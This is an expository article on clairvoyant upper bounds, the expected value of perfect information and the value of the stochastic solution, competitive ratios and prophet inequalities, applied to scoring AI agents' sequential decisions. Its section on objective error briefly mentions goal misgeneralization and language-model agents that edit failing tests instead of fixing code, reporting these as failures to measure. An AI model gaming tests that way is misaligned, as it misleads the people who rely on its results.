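# Clairvoyant upper bounds in the evaluation of sequential decisions by AI agents

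## What an agent's shortfall is measured against

A clairvoyant upper bound is the average reward a decision-maker would earn if it knew in advance how every uncertain event would turn out. Nobody can beat it on average, so it is a ceiling for any task where decisions come before the facts they depend on, such as stocking a shop or assigning jobs to servers. Operations researchers use these bounds to judge whether a rule of thumb is good enough when the true optimum is too hard to compute. Some evaluators of AI agents also use them, scoring an agent by its shortfall, which is the bound minus the agent's reward.

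Part of an agent's shortfall against a clairvoyant is reward that no agent without foresight could have collected. The rest may come from bad forecasts, from bad choices despite good forecasts, or from the agent pursuing something other than its score. Whether the comparison can separate these parts depends a good deal on what the clairvoyant is allowed to know and what other benchmarks the evaluator has.

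### The decision problem

*On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (Powell, 2020) describes a sequential decision problem as one in which decisions alternate with new information. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which may be negative. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action based on what it has seen so far.

Usually the world also has a state that the agent cannot see directly. The standard model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) sets it out compactly. Each action yields a reward and moves the environment to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent then gets an observation that carries some information about the new state. From its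 history of actions and observations, it can work out a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. A correct belief sums up the whole history, so a policy can use the belief alone without losing anything. The value of a policy is the expected total of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) applies the same model to agents built on large language models that navigate and browse the web. These agents act on the accumulated record of the interaction, never on the underlying state.

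The most important rule here is that a policy may not use what it has not yet seen. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, call this temporal feasibility, or nonanticipativity. If two possible futures look identical up to Tuesday, the policy must do the same thing on Tuesday in both. A clairvoyant breaks only this rule. It pays the same prices and chooses from the same actions as the agent.

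### A shop that orders before it knows demand

Suppose an agent runs a shop that sells one perishable product. Each morning it orders units at 4 apiece, and during the day it sells them at 10. Any units left in the evening are worthless. Daily demand is 20 units with probability 0.5, 60 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.2. One day's demand doesn't help predict the next day's, and the shop's sales records are long enough to establish these probabilities.

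The clairvoyant orders exactly what customers will buy and makes 6 on every unit. Mean demand is 48 units (0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 100), so the clairvoyant's expected profit is 6 × 48 = 288 a day.

An agent without foresight can find the best order by comparing each extra unit's expected revenue with its cost of 4. The first 20 units always sell, for a profit of 6 each. Units 21 to 60 sell only if demand is 60 or more, which happens half the time, so each brings in 5 on average, for an expected profit of 1. Units 61 to 100 sell one day in five and bring in 2 on average, which is less than they cost. The best order is therefore 60 units, with an expected profit of 20 × 6 + 40 × 1 = 160.

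A tempting shortcut is to order the mean, 48 units. That earns 148.

| Order | Profit if demand is 20 | If 60 | If 100 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant (matches demand) | 120 | 360 | 600 | 288 |
| 60 units | −40 | 360 | 360 | 160 |
| 48 units | 8 | 288 | 288 | 148 |

The difference of 128 between the first two rows is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and the difference of 12 between the last two is the value of the stochastic solution (VSS).

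### Three references

The clairvoyant bound is E[max r(a, ω)], where ω is everything the world will do, r is the resulting reward, and the maximum runs over sequences of actions a. The clairvoyant knows ω before choosing, so it picks a separate sequence for each ω. The same-information optimum is max E[r(π, ω)], where the maximum runs over policies π that obey the no-foresight rule, and the policy is chosen before ω is known.

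A third reference, between these two, uses the hidden present state but not the future. Suppose that half of the shop's days are quiet, with a demand of 20, and that a fair is in town on the other half, when demand is 60 with probability 0.6 or 100 with probability 0.4. The overall odds are the same as before. A shopkeeper with the fair's calendar orders 20 on quiet days and earns 120. On fair days, an order of 60 always sells out and earns 360, and no other order does better. The average is 240. An evaluator who takes the calendar from the simulator's internals to score an agent that had no calendar penalizes the agent for missing 80 of profit that it had no way of earning. Any comparison policy that uses something the agent cannot see, whether the fair or the future, is a privileged reference.

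Evaluators and planners like references of this middle kind because they take little computation. Once the state is visible, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes solving that easier problem and averaging its values over the agent's belief. The result is a valid upper bound on what the agent can earn, but it can be loose. In a guessing game that Krale and colleagues use as their running example, the world is in one of two equally likely states and the agent earns 1 for naming the right one. It may also wait, which yields no information and may flip the state. The best policy guesses at once and earns 0.5. A bound that assumes the state will become visible after one step equals the discount factor γ, which is 0.9 or more, because such an agent would wait, look and then guess correctly. This bound also ranks waiting,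 which is useless in the real game, above guessing at once. If the state becomes visible one step late, the bound drops to 0.8γ, which is still well above 0.5.

Brown and Smith prove that more information never lowers such a bound, but how much it raises the bound depends on the information. In one of their inventory problems, the purchase price and the mean demand each drift between three levels over five periods, and the buyer sees the current levels before ordering. With highly variable demand, the best policy has an expected cost of 644. If the buyer knows every future price level and demand level in advance, the cost falls only to about 637. If the buyer also knows exactly how many units customers will want, it falls to 300. Both buyers know more than the agent would, so an evaluator could call either of them "the oracle", and the term alone doesn't specify which bound was used.

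The third reference, the same-information optimum, is the fair standard for a decision-maker without foresight. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) illustrates this with an umbrella. Someone who carries one because the forecast justified it made no mistake, even if the day stays dry, and a researcher should score the choice against the forecast. In the shop, on a day when demand happens to be 100, a reckless order of 100 units earns 600 and the order with the best average earns 360, but the reckless order averages only 80. The same-information optimum is a ceiling on average results, so a lucky agent can exceed it on any given day.

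Finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case. Evaluators therefore often settle for a same-information reference, a computable policy that acts on the agent's own observations and may fall short of the optimum. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a supply-chain benchmark for language-model agents, uses one that updates probabilities exactly and then tests candidate orders on simulated futures. A strong enough agent could in principle beat such a reference, so the reference's score is not an upper bound.

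The clairvoyant is easiest to define when the uncertainty is exogenous, meaning that the randomness unfolds the same way whatever the agent does. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) studies problems of this type, such as placing jobs on cloud servers, where the operator's choice of server has no direct effect on which requests arrive next. In such problems, an evaluator can replay one recorded history under different actions and find the best sequence for that history, called the hindsight optimum. In a negotiation, the other side reacts to each offer, so a single recording does not show what would have happened if the agent had made different offers. Brown and Smith point out that a modeller can always rewrite such a problem so that the random draws do not depend on the actions, but different rewritings may lead to different bounds.

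How often an agent's actions match the clairvoyant's is also a poor measure of its performance. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of a sailor who must choose a route before knowing the wind. With an east wind (probability 0.49), the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. With a west wind (0.51), the first takes 50 and the second takes 51. The first route averages 74.5 units and the second 26.5, so a sailor without foresight should always take the second. The clairvoyant takes the first on 51% of trips, saving one unit each time. An agent that always took the first route would therefore match the clairvoyant more often than one that always took the second, but its trips would take nearly three times as long on average.

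### Three kinds of error

A comparison with the best order of 60 units, instead of with the clairvoyant, shows the agent's avoidable shortfall. This shortfall can arise in different ways.

Forecasting error is reward lost because the agent's beliefs are worse than its observations allow. An agent that misreads the sales records and expects a demand of 40 every day orders 40 units and earns 140, which is 20 less than it would have earned by reading them correctly. If the records support a probability of 0.2 for a demand of 100, an agent that assigns that probability makes no forecasting error, whether or not 100 customers come.

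Policy error is reward lost because the agent chooses badly given its own beliefs and the stated objective. The agent that knows the odds but still orders the mean loses 12 this way. An agent that reasons to the right diagnosis and then fails to act on it also loses reward through policy error. Deb and Krishnan call this failure the knowing-doing gap.

Hullman and colleagues divide the same process into more steps, for human subjects. A person can start from the wrong prior, fail to extract the information shown, update incorrectly, or choose the wrong action. In the terms used here, the first three are forecasting errors and the last is a policy error. They add that a person who has misunderstood the task may go wrong at every step, and that experimenters often leave the task open to misunderstanding. Of 39 studies that reported flawed human decisions with AI advice, only 10 gave participants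 enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the right answer.

Objective error is the reward an agent loses by pursuing something other than the objective on which the evaluator scores it. An agent that aims never to turn a customer away orders 100 units every day and earns 80, half of what it could, even if its forecasts and execution are perfect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trained agent that, in new levels of a video game, could still get through the level but no longer pursued the goal of collecting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a system as having the wrong goal only if it was capable of achieving the intended one. Language-model agents can also deviate in more ordinary ways, such as editing failing tests instead of fixing the code. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which sorts more than 3,600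 failures, classifies this as an "alignment" failure and has a separate category for faulty logic.

An evaluator wants to know which error occurred because the remedies differ. Deb and Krishnan recommend better support for inference when an agent misreads its world, and better ways of eliciting a good policy when it reads the world correctly but acts badly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, tries the first type of remedy by giving the agent correct probabilities about its counterpart and leaving it to decide what to offer. Neither type of remedy is likely to help an agent with the wrong objective, whose training or instructions have to change. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of how the world responds. If the agent is systematically wrong about what counts as reward, making that model more accurate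 is the wrong remedy and can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Research priorities depend on a related distinction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide AI models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts. They interpret their results as suggesting that failures are more likely to resemble occasional industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. But consistent errors alone do not establish that an agent has the wrong goal, since the agent that orders 48 units every morning is completely consistent and is only planning badly.

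Now suppose another agent has run the original shop for a long time, with no fair and no calendar, and has averaged 120 a day, which is 168 below the clairvoyant. What went wrong?

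## What perfect information and planning for uncertainty are worth

The agent that averaged 120 a day earned 168 less than the clairvoyant. The best order without foresight earns 160, so the agent could have avoided only 40 of that shortfall. The other 128 is the shop's EVPI, the difference between what the clairvoyant earns and what the best order without foresight earns. It is the same for every agent that runs the shop on the same information, because neither amount depends on the agent.

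Planning for average demand would account for only 12 of the other 40, because the shop's VSS is 12, so this agent must have been doing something else.

### Why the values come in this order

W is the clairvoyant bound and S is the same-information optimum. The average-scenario plan, ā, is the plan that would be best if every uncertain quantity took its average value, and its expected reward is A = E[r(ā, ω)].

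Then W ≥ S ≥ A. The first inequality holds because a clairvoyant could copy what the best policy without foresight does in any future ω, and so earns at least as much in each one and therefore on average. The second holds because ā needs no foresight, and S is the best that any policy without foresight can do. EVPI is W − S and VSS is S − A, so neither can be negative. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) states the result in this form. Much of the older literature minimizes costs, which reverses the inequalities.

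The copying argument assumes that the clairvoyant may do everything the agent may do, and limits on probabilities can break that assumption. Suppose a depot may run out of stock with a probability of at most 0.1, and that demand is 20 with probability 0.9 and 1,000 otherwise. A manager without foresight complies by stocking 20 every day. If the limit applies to each day given what the manager knows, a clairvoyant has to stock 1,000 whenever it foresees the larger demand, and pays far more on average. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* gives an example with such constraints in which the value of perfect information is negative. An evaluator whose task has a rule such as "at most 1% failures" should therefore hold the clairvoyant to the same overall rate as the agent, because otherwise the agent may outperform the clairvoyant's supposed upper bound.

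### The farmer's fields

The standard textbook example, from Birge and Louveaux's *Introduction to Stochastic Programming* (2011), is more complex than the shop. A farmer must divide 500 acres between wheat, corn and sugar beets before knowing the weather. The farmer needs 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn for cattle feed, sells any surplus, and buys any shortfall at 40% above the selling price. Sugar beets sell at $36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons, and at $10 a ton beyond it. Yields of all three crops are average, 20% above average or 20% below, with equal probability.

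For average yields, the best plan is 120 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 300 of beets. The plan with the highest expected profit is 170 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 250 of beets. The table shows each plan's profit in each season, calculated from the textbook's prices and yields.

| Plan | Good year | Average year | Bad year | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant (new plan each year) | $167,667 | $118,600 | $59,950 | $115,406 |
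| Best plan without foresight | $167,000 | $109,350 | $48,820 | $108,390 |
| Plan for average yields | $148,000 | $118,600 | $55,120 | $107,240 |

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is $7,016 a year, and the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) is $1,150. *Efficient Stochastic Programming in Julia* (2019), which presents a software package for such problems, computes the same VSS and an EVPI of 7,015.6.

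The plan for average yields beats the best plan in two seasons out of three. It does worse overall because in good years its 300 acres of beets produce 1,200 tons more than the quota. The best plan grows exactly the 6,000-ton quota in a good year and falls short of it in the others. An evaluator who watched one average season and one bad one would rank the two plans in the wrong order, so a VSS has to be calculated from expected values, not from a handful of outcomes.

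The average-yield farmer would also be disappointed, expecting $118,600, which is more than even the clairvoyant earns on average, and getting $107,240. The shopkeeper who plans for a demand of 48 likewise expects 288 and gets 148. Whenever the profit that the average-scenario plan predicts is at least W, the gap between its predicted and actual profit is at least the sum of EVPI and VSS. In the shop the gap is 140, which equals the sum of 128 and 12, and on the farm it is $11,360, against a sum of $8,166. Calculating the gap takes one optimization without uncertainty and a simulation of the resulting plan, so an evaluator can use it to show that both quantities are small when nobody can compute S.

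### Two quantities with separate histories

EVPI came out of decision analysis. Raiffa and Schlaifer included it in their 1961 book on statistical decision theory, and Howard used a clairvoyant to explain it in "Information Value Theory" (1966), asking what a company should pay a spy for a rival's bid. In *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970), Avriel and Williams applied the idea to planning by linear and convex programming. They described EVPI as an upper limit on what any survey or investigation of the uncertain events could be worth. They also noted that calculating EVPI exactly is often prohibitive, and derived bounds on it.

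VSS grew out of the common practice in mathematical programming of replacing every random quantity with its average and solving the easier problem. Madansky (1959), in *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming*, called the clairvoyant's situation "wait-and-see" and the ordinary planner's "here-and-now", and set out the inequalities relating them to the average-scenario plan. Madansky's better-known 1960 paper, *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems*, gives bounds, as well as conditions under which planning with averages loses nothing. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*, treated the loss from planning with averages as a quantity in its own right.

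### Neither limits the other

In the shop the EVPI is more than ten times the VSS, and on the farm it is about six times as large. But the EVPI is not always larger than the VSS, and a task can have a large value for one and a small value for the other.

Suppose a hidden quantity w is −1 or 1 with equal chance. Acting yields w² − 0.5 and not acting yields 0. Since w² is 1 either way, acting always yields 0.5. An agent without foresight can work this out and act, and a clairvoyant can do no better, so EVPI is 0. An agent that plans for the average value of w, which is 0, expects acting to yield −0.5. It therefore doesn't act and gets 0, which makes the VSS 0.5. Its disappointment is 0, since it also expected 0. The bound from disappointment fails here because the agent's prediction was below W.

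The reverse case arises if only the shop's demand distribution changes, so that demand is 0 with probability 0.3, 48 with probability 0.4 and 96 with probability 0.3. The mean is still 48 and the clairvoyant still earns 288. The first 48 units are worth ordering because they sell with probability 0.7, but the next 48 are not, because they sell with probability 0.3. Ordering the mean is therefore the best an agent can do, and it earns 144. EVPI is 144 and VSS is 0, so ignoring the spread in demand costs nothing, even though the variance is about 1,382, up from 976 in the original shop.

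Madansky's own illustration is of the same type. A factory ships goods to an outlet at $1 apiece, before knowing a demand that is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 120, and covers any shortage locally at $2 apiece. The best shipment is 95, which is also the mean demand, and the expected cost is $107.50. Madansky gives the clairvoyant's cost as $95, for an EVPI of $12.50 and a VSS of 0. (That calculation leaves out the factory's stock limit of 100 items. With the limit, the clairvoyant's expected cost is $99 and the EVPI is $8.50, but the VSS is still 0.)

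Neither the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) nor the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) gives an upper or lower bound on the other. One can produce any pair of non-negative values by combining a problem where only VSS is positive with an unrelated problem where only EVPI is positive, then scaling the stakes of each.

Some problems have a VSS of zero because of their structure. Suppose an agent sets a dial to a and loses (a − w)², where w is unknown. The loss expands to a² − 2aw + w². The only term that involves both a and w is linear in w, so the best choice depends only on the mean of w. Setting the dial to that mean is optimal and gives an expected loss equal to the variance of w. A clairvoyant loses nothing, so EVPI equals the variance and can be arbitrarily large while VSS stays at zero. Madansky proves a condition of this kind for linear programs, and engineers who control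 systems with quadratic costs rely on the same property, which they call certainty equivalence.

### When decisions come in stages

So far each agent has made one decision and then found out what happened. An agent that decides repeatedly learns as it goes, which reduces the clairvoyant's advantage.

The example of the shop with a fair and no calendar can be extended to a weekend in which any fair stays for both days. Stock still perishes overnight. On Saturday the best order is 60, which earns 160 on average, as before. By evening the agent knows from its sales whether the fair is in town, because a quiet day sells only 20 units. On Sunday it can order as if it had the calendar, so it averages 240. The weekend's same-information optimum is therefore 400, the clairvoyant averages 576, and EVPI is 176. If the two days were unconnected, EVPI would be 256.

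The average-scenario plan now has two versions. An agent that fixes both orders on Saturday morning orders 48 each day and earns 296, so the VSS is 104. An agent that re-plans on Sunday, using the average demand given what it saw on Saturday, orders 20 after a quiet day and 76 after a busy one. It earns 388, so the VSS is 12. Anyone who reports a VSS for a multi-step task has to specify the version. The re-planning version is usually more informative for an AI agent that reads new observations at every step.

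Even an agent that re-plans has no reason to learn more about demand if it treats demand as known to be 48. Suppose that on an ordinary single day the agent can buy the fair's calendar for 30. The best policy is to buy it and earn 240 − 30 = 210. The average-scenario agent would turn the calendar down at any price, and earns 148. The VSS rises from 12 to 62, and the EVPI falls from 128 to 78. Both quantities therefore depend on whether an agent can search, ask or run a test, even when the customers and prices stay the same.

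Over longer horizons, the value of perfect information tends to fall as time passes. Dempster's 1981 paper *The Expected Value of Perfect Information in the Optimal Evolution of Stochastic Systems* shows that the marginal value of perfect information is a supermartingale, meaning its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. Tracking this value can help a planner decide when to stop allowing for randomness. Birge's *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs* gives conditions under which a plan that ignores randomness leads to the same decisions as the full calculation.

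### Partial and noisy information

Many agents get partial information before they decide, though few get perfect information. The value of a signal s that arrives before the decision is E[max E(r | s)] − S, where the maximum is the best expected reward once the agent has seen s, and the outer expectation averages over the signals it might see. When the signal comes from a sample or a trial, statisticians call this value the expected value of sample information. The value of a signal cannot be negative for an agent that uses it properly, since the agent could ignore the signal, and it cannot exceed EVPI.

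The fair's calendar is worth 240 − 160 = 80. If the calendar is unreliable, and each entry is right with probability q, then units 21 to 60 sell with probability q after a "fair" entry and 1 − q after a "quiet" one. Each unit needs a 40% chance of selling to cover its cost, so at q = 0.55 these units are worth ordering after either entry. The agent always orders 60, and the calendar is worth nothing. Once q exceeds 0.6, the calendar is worth 200 × (q − 0.6), which gives 40 at q = 0.8 and 80 for a perfect calendar. Information is worth something only when it can change the decision. If an accurate hint doesn't improve an agent's results, it may be a hint that even an ideal agent could not have used.

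The values of separate pieces of information also do not sum to the value of having them all, and Howard's bidding example shows why. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 96 (in thousands of dollars) and the lowest rival bid, independently, anywhere from 0 to 192. The best uninformed bid is 120, which wins with probability 0.375 and makes an average profit of 72 when it wins, so the expected profit is 27.

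| What the company learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | – |
| Its own cost | 28 | 1 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54 | 27 |
| Both | 56 | 29 |

The two facts together are worth 29, which is more than the sum of their separate values, 1 and 27. Knowing the cost helps more once the company knows the rival's bid, since it can then tell which contracts would lose money.

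In other cases the mismatch is much larger. If an agent earns 1 for saying correctly whether two hidden coins match, seeing either coin alone is worth nothing, but seeing both is worth 0.5. When information is duplicated, the separate values add up to more than the combined value. If two forecasters each know the shop's demand exactly, either forecast alone is worth 128, and the two together are also worth 128.

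An evaluator therefore cannot divide EVPI among the facts an agent was missing without first choosing an order in which to reveal them. In the shop, if the calendar is revealed first, it is worth 80 and exact demand adds 48. If exact demand is revealed first, it is worth 128 and the calendar adds nothing.

### Using the two quantities to judge an agent

If R is the agent's expected reward, its shortfall against the clairvoyant is W − R = (W − S) + (S − R). The first term is EVPI, which nobody should blame on the agent, and the second is the avoidable shortfall.

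EVPI depends on what the agent can see, though not on how well it performs. If the shopkeeper gets a free and reliable calendar, the EVPI drops from 128 to 48, while the clairvoyant bound stays at 288. A shopkeeper who averages 160 without the calendar is doing as well as possible, but one who averages 160 with it could average 80 more. Both fall 128 short of the clairvoyant bound, so a benchmark that reports only this gap gives them the same score. The same thing can happen when one AI agent has a search tool or a longer memory and another does not.

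VSS measures the loss from a single policy error, which is to treat uncertain quantities as if they were sure to take their average values. It doesn't measure the loss from bad planning in general, since other errors can lose more or less. Ordering 20 units every day is a different error, and it loses 40 against the best order. Ordering 55 loses 5, which is less than the VSS.

An evaluator can use VSS to check whether a task tests the handling of uncertainty. In the shop where demand is 0, 48 or 96, an agent that considers only the mean gets a perfect score. A benchmark built from such tasks could not distinguish it from an agent that had weighed the odds. For planners, Birge and Louveaux consider VSS more relevant when no further information is available, and EVPI more relevant when deciding whether to pay for more forecasting or exploration.

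A large VSS suggests that the full problem is worth solving, but it may be too hard. In *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, Maggioni and Wallace (2012) examine how good the average-scenario plan is in this situation. On the farm, that plan correctly gives 80 acres to corn, and its whole loss comes from planting beets on 50 acres that should have gone to wheat.

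Errors in the underlying model carry over to both EVPI and VSS. *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, a set of course notes that works through the farmer's problem, warns that both values depend on the list of scenarios when that list only approximates the real uncertainty, and recommends also evaluating them on a different set. If an evaluator has to replace S with a computable reference that falls short of it, the estimated EVPI is too high. The evaluation then counts some of what the agent could have earned as an unavoidable loss, and so overrates the agent.

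Comparing these values between tasks is harder still. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures of what information is worth to a risk-averse decision-maker: the increase in expected utility and the highest price the decision-maker would pay. The two measures rank pieces of information in the same order within one decision problem, but not necessarily across different problems. Even without risk aversion, if two shops face the same odds but one trades at a thousand times the scale, its EVPI is a thousand times larger. Evaluators who want to average over many tasks therefore often report an agent's reward as a fraction of the clairvoyant's.

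## Guarantees stated as a fraction of the hindsight optimum

In the original shop, the best order without foresight earns 160 of the clairvoyant's 288, or 56%. The agent that averaged 120 a day earned 42%. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied such fractions since the 1970s. They usually look for the fraction of the hindsight optimum that a decision rule is guaranteed to reach on every problem of a given type, not just one.

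### Renting or buying skis

A rule's competitive ratio is the lowest value, over all inputs, of its reward divided by the hindsight optimum for the same input. For a loss, the ratio is the highest value instead, so it is never below 1 and smaller is better. The definition uses no probabilities, and the ratio holds even if an adversary who knows the rule picks the input.

The usual first example is ski rental. A skier doesn't know how long the season will last, and each day can either rent skis for 1 or buy them for 10. A clairvoyant skier rents throughout if the season is shorter than 10 days and otherwise buys on the first day, so the hindsight optimum is a total cost equal to the smaller of 10 and the number of days.

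*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) describes the break-even rule of renting for the first b − 1 days and buying on day b. Take b = 10. If the season ends before day 10, the skier has only rented, as the clairvoyant did. If it reaches day 10, the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19 and the clairvoyant pays 10, so the ratio is at most 1.9. In general, the bound is 2 − 1/b, which approaches 2 as b grows.

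No fixed buying day does better than day 10. If the skier buys on day k and the season ends that evening, the skier has paid k − 1 in rent and 10 for skis used once. When k is 10 or less, the clairvoyant pays k, so the ratio is 1 + 9/k, which is lowest at k = 10, where it equals 1.9. When k is more than 10, the clairvoyant pays 10 and the skier pays at least 20, so the ratio is at least 2. If the skier never buys, the ratio has no upper limit. Choosing the buying day at random lowers the ratio to about 1.58, provided the adversary sets the season's length without seeing which day was drawn.

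The rule with the best competitive ratio can be a poor choice for someone who knows the odds. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) gives an example in which, when b = 10, the season lasts 5 or 20 days with equal probability. Buying at once costs 10, the lowest average cost possible without foresight. The clairvoyant pays 7.5 on average. The break-even rule costs 5 in short seasons and 19 in long ones, an average of 12, because it guards against season lengths that the skier knows will not occur.

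### How much a bad forecast can cost

Suppose the skier has a forecast that the season will last y days, and it actually lasts x days. The forecast's error is η = |x − y|. The simplest policy is to trust the forecast, buying on the first day if y is at least b and renting throughout otherwise.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this policy costs at most η more than the hindsight optimum. If the forecast is long and the season short, the skier pays b when the optimum is x. Since b is at most y, it is also at most x + η. If the forecast is short and the season long, the skier pays x in rent when the optimum is b. Since the forecast was below b, x is less than b + η. The ratio of the skier's cost to the optimum, however, has no upper bound. With b = 10, a forecast of 5 days followed by a season of 1,000 costs the skier 1,000 instead of 10.

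A more careful policy uses the forecast only to move the buying day. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, with lower values for more trust. After a long forecast the skier buys on day λb, and after a short one on day b/λ, rounding up in both cases. The ratio of cost to hindsight optimum (OPT) is then at most

min{ 1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT) }.

The ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is perfect, a bound called the rule's consistency, and at most 1 + 1/λ for any forecast, a bound called its robustness. If b is 10 and λ is 0.5, a correct long forecast leads the skier to buy on day 5 and pay 14 instead of the optimal 10. After a wrong short forecast, the skier buys on day 20 and may pay 29 instead of 10. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) credits Wei and Zhang with the proof that no deterministic rule can improve either bound without worsening the other.

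This is the closest that theory comes to measuring the loss from forecasting error, but the formula gives only an upper limit, so an evaluator can't use it to work out an agent's actual loss. If the forecast is 60 days and the season lasts 100, η is 40, yet a skier who trusts the forecast buys on the first day and loses nothing. The error η also includes bad luck, because it measures the distance from the forecast to what happened. A skier who correctly expects 5 or 20 days with equal probability will be off by at least 7.5 days on average, whatever single number the skier forecasts.

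Cui and Dinitz avoid this problem by changing both the forecast and the benchmark. Their forecast gives a probability for each possible season length, and they measure the skier's excess cost over the best policy for the true probabilities. In the example with 5 or 20 days, measuring against the hindsight optimum instead would add 2.5 to the excess cost, which no forecaster could have saved.

They measure a forecast's error by the earth mover's distance, the average number of days by which the probability must shift to turn the forecast into the truth. Even a small error can be expensive. Suppose the forecast is 5 or 20 days with equal probability, and the skier decides to rent for five days and then buy, which costs the same on average as buying at once if the forecast is right. If the short season actually lasts 6 days, half the probability has moved by one day, so the distance is 0.5.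 The skier now buys on day 6 in every season and pays 15, when buying at once would have cost 10.

Half a day of forecast error has therefore cost the skier 5. Cui and Dinitz prove that in general no rule can keep the loss proportional to the distance, even with an extra allowance of order b^0.9. Their rule is to buy about √b days after the best buying day for the forecast. In the example, a delay of three days reduces the skier's average cost from 15 to 12. With a further safeguard for very bad forecasts, the rule's excess cost is at most of order √b times the distance or 1, whichever is larger, and never more than order b log b.

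Calibration can also support a guarantee. A forecaster is calibrated if, across many forecasts, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) describes a ski-rental rule for which the expected ratio of its cost to the clairvoyant's is at most 1.8 when its advice is calibrated. The rule matches the clairvoyant when the advice is perfect.

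All these results are about rules designed to use a forecast in a particular way. An AI agent comes with no such rule. To apply Cui and Dinitz's approach to an agent, an evaluator would need the true probabilities, the agent's own probabilities, and some knowledge of how the agent acts on them.

### One choice among random offers

If the distribution of inputs is known, a guarantee can apply to the average result instead of to every input. Suppose an agent sees n independent random offers, one at a time, and knows the distribution of each. It can accept only one, and can't go back to one it has turned down. A prophet, who sees all the offers beforehand, takes the largest. The prophet inequality guarantees that the agent can earn at least half as much as the prophet on average.

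*Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality* (Zhang, 2026) credits the result to Krengel and Sucheston in the 1970s and notes that Samuel-Cahn later achieved it with a single threshold. For the proof, let M be the largest offer and E[M] the prophet's average reward. The agent sets a threshold τ = E[M]/2 and accepts the first offer above it. Let p be the probability that at least one offer exceeds τ.

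When the agent accepts an offer, its reward is τ plus the surplus by which the offer exceeds τ. The τ part contributes pτ on average, because the agent accepts an offer with probability p. The probability that the agent is still waiting when a given offer Xᵢ arrives is at least 1 − p, because that is the probability that no offer exceeds τ. Whether it is still waiting depends only on earlier offers, which are independent of Xᵢ, so the average surplus from Xᵢ is at least (1 − p) times the average of max(Xᵢ − τ, 0).

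Adding these up over all the offers gives at least (1 − p) times the average of max(M − τ, 0), since the largest offer is one of them. That average is in turn at least E[M] − τ. The agent's expected reward is then at least

pτ + (1 − p)(E[M] − τ).

Since τ is half of E[M], E[M] − τ is also E[M]/2, and so is the whole expression. A threshold that the largest offer exceeds with probability one half gives the same guarantee.

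Two offers are enough to show that no rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's average. The first offer is 1 for certain. The second is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The prophet takes the 10 when it is coming and the 1 otherwise, and averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. An agent without foresight averages 1 whether it takes the first offer or waits, so the best possible ratio is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If the second offer is 100 with probability 0.01, the prophet averages 1.99 and the best ratio falls to about 0.503. Making the second offer larger and proportionally less likely brings the ratio arbitrarily close to one half.

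The agent in this example has made no mistake, and the missing 0.9 is all EVPI. It could recover some of this only by learning about the future. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, study an agent whose forecast of the largest offer is never too high and is always at least a fraction α of the true value. If the agent knows α, it can guarantee 1/(2 − α) of the prophet's reward, and no rule can guarantee more. The guarantee rises from 1/2 with a worthless forecast to 1 with a perfect one. If the agent doesn't know α and wants to keep the guarantee of 1/2 in case the forecast is worthless, it can't guarantee more than 3/4 when the forecast is perfect. The forecast adds information that the agent's observations don't contain, so the formula measures the value of that information and not the agent's errors.

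### What the agent knows about the offers

The guarantee improves to about 0.745 when all the offers come from one known distribution. It drops to 1/e, about 0.37, when they come from one unknown distribution. The agent can then use the rule from the secretary problem, in which a company interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. The company rejects roughly the first 37% and then takes the first candidate who is better than all the earlier ones.

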